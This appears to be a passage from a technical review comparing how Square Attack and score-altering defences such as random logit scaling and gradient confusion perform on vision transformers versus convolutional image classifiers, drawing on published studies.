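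The explanation is that a convolutional network responds to a stripe wherever it appears, so every copy adds to the effect, while the fully connected network had only seen a stripe in one place. This is a good reason to start from a pattern that repeats across the image, but a weaker reason to use stripes, because stripes were all these networks had learned to recognise. The repetition should also have some effect on a transformer, because vertical stripes change all 14 patches in a column in the same way, and the shared weights turn that change into the same shift in each patch.

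### Do transformers respond to different frequencies?

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) found that transformers learn features with less high-frequency information than those of convolutional networks, which they see as one reason transformers are more robust. Benz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. If so, coarse squares should work well against transformers.

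In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) found that white-box attacks produced perturbations concentrated at low frequencies on ResNet-50 but spread over the whole spectrum on transformers. This would make coarse squares a worse match for transformers. The gradient measurements described earlier also showed that a transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

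These findings may be compatible. A layer with a stride of 16 cannot distinguish a fine wave from certain coarse ones, so a high-frequency change in the pixels can become a low-frequency change from patch to patch. The learned features could then be smooth while the network remained sensitive to fine detail in its input. This sensitivity matters more to an attacker than the smoothness of the features.

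### Lining squares up with the patches

An attack could align its squares with the grid of patches so that they cover whole patches exactly, which would make no sense against a convolutional network. A 50-pixel square at a random position contains 4.8 complete patches on average. A 48-pixel square aligned with the grid always contains nine, although it changes 8% fewer pixels. A randomly placed 25-pixel square contains only 0.4 on average, and a square narrower than 16 pixels cannot contain any. Only experiments can show whether covering complete patches matters, since a partly covered patch also changes its response.

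*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) gives some related evidence from adversarial patches, which are small areas that the attacker can change freely. It found transformers more vulnerable than ResNets when the area was the size of one input patch. This was still true when the area was placed at random, so the weakness did not depend on exact alignment with the input patches. Swin transformers, which restrict attention to a local region, were about as robust as convolutional networks. These results may not carry over to Square Attack, because an optimised patch changes the image much more strongly than a faint one-coloured square.

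The number of queries a label-only attack needs depends on how well its patterns suit the network, as well as on how fragile the network is. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) compared attacks designed for convolutional networks with one designed for transformers. The transformers looked more robust than the convolutional networks under the older attacks but less robust under the new one. Adding the new attack's strategies to two older attacks improved them on transformers and made them worse on convolutional networks.

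Aldahdooh and colleagues tested whether Square Attack's perturbations transfer from one network to another. They used 1,000 images that every network classified correctly, budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, and 300 rounds. Perturbations found on transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that squares mainly disturb local features, to which transformers are less sensitive. A simpler possible explanation is that Square Attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so on an easily fooled network it stops early, with a perturbation that may be too weak to fool other networks. Running the search for the same number of rounds on every network, even after it succeeds, would remove this bias.

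*Patch-Fool* (2022) criticises early comparisons of this kind, including the one by Aldahdooh and colleagues, for using weak attacks, old transformer designs or poorly performing versions of the models. The 2026 results are more reliable in this respect, but they compare ready-made networks whose training may differ.

### Defences that change the scores

A model can also resist Square Attack without being less sensitive to squares. For example, if the model returns altered scores, the attacker will keep some squares that hurt the attack and reject some that would help it.

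Random logit scaling multiplies the raw scores by a new random factor for every query. In the version Javeri and colleagues tested, the factor lies between 0.5 and 10. If a candidate gets a factor of 0.6, its margin looks very small, so the attacker keeps it. A later square that reduces the true margin by 10% will look like an improvement only if its own factor is below 0.67, which has a probability of less than 2%, so one low factor can block progress for many queries. On CIFAR-10, Dashtbani and colleagues reduced Square Attack's success rate to about 21% on VGG-16 and 40% on ResNet-18.

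The gradient confusion defence, which uses no randomness, keeps the predicted label but changes the other information in the scores, so that the loss the attacker sees has a different gradient from the true loss. Javeri and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often this misleads the attacker. A small random step raises one loss and lowers the other with a probability of θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. In two dimensions, these steps fill two wedges, each with an angle of θ. During attacks on CIFAR-10, the average angle stayed at about 25° to 28°, which gives an error rate of roughly 15%.

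An error rate of 15% seems too low to explain the defence's success. A search that follows a gradient with a 27° error should still make 89% of its normal progress, since cos 27° is 0.89. Yet the defence cut Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 by more than two thirds. The theorem also assumes steps much smaller than a 2ε change to a square, and its guarantee weakens as steps grow. Perhaps the search often reaches a point where no square seems to lower the visible loss, although the true margin could still fall. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their angle measurements do not establish the cause.

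The defence leaves the network as sensitive as before. It never changes the predicted label, so any perturbation that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one, although the attacker has more trouble finding it. For the same reason, the defence gives no protection against attacks that use only labels.

Successes on the first few queries depend mostly on the stripes and hardly at all on the scores, so such defences do little to prevent them. Results on defended networks therefore give another indication of how well the stripes work on transformers. Against AAA, an older defence that reshapes the scores, Square Attack succeeded on 47.1% of images for ResNet-50, after 34 queries on average, and on 26.7% for ViT-B/16, after 92. This supports Krone and colleagues' suspicion that the stripes suit transformers less well, unless the defence itself works better on a transformer. Submitting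 the stripes alone to both undefended networks would settle the matter with one query per image.
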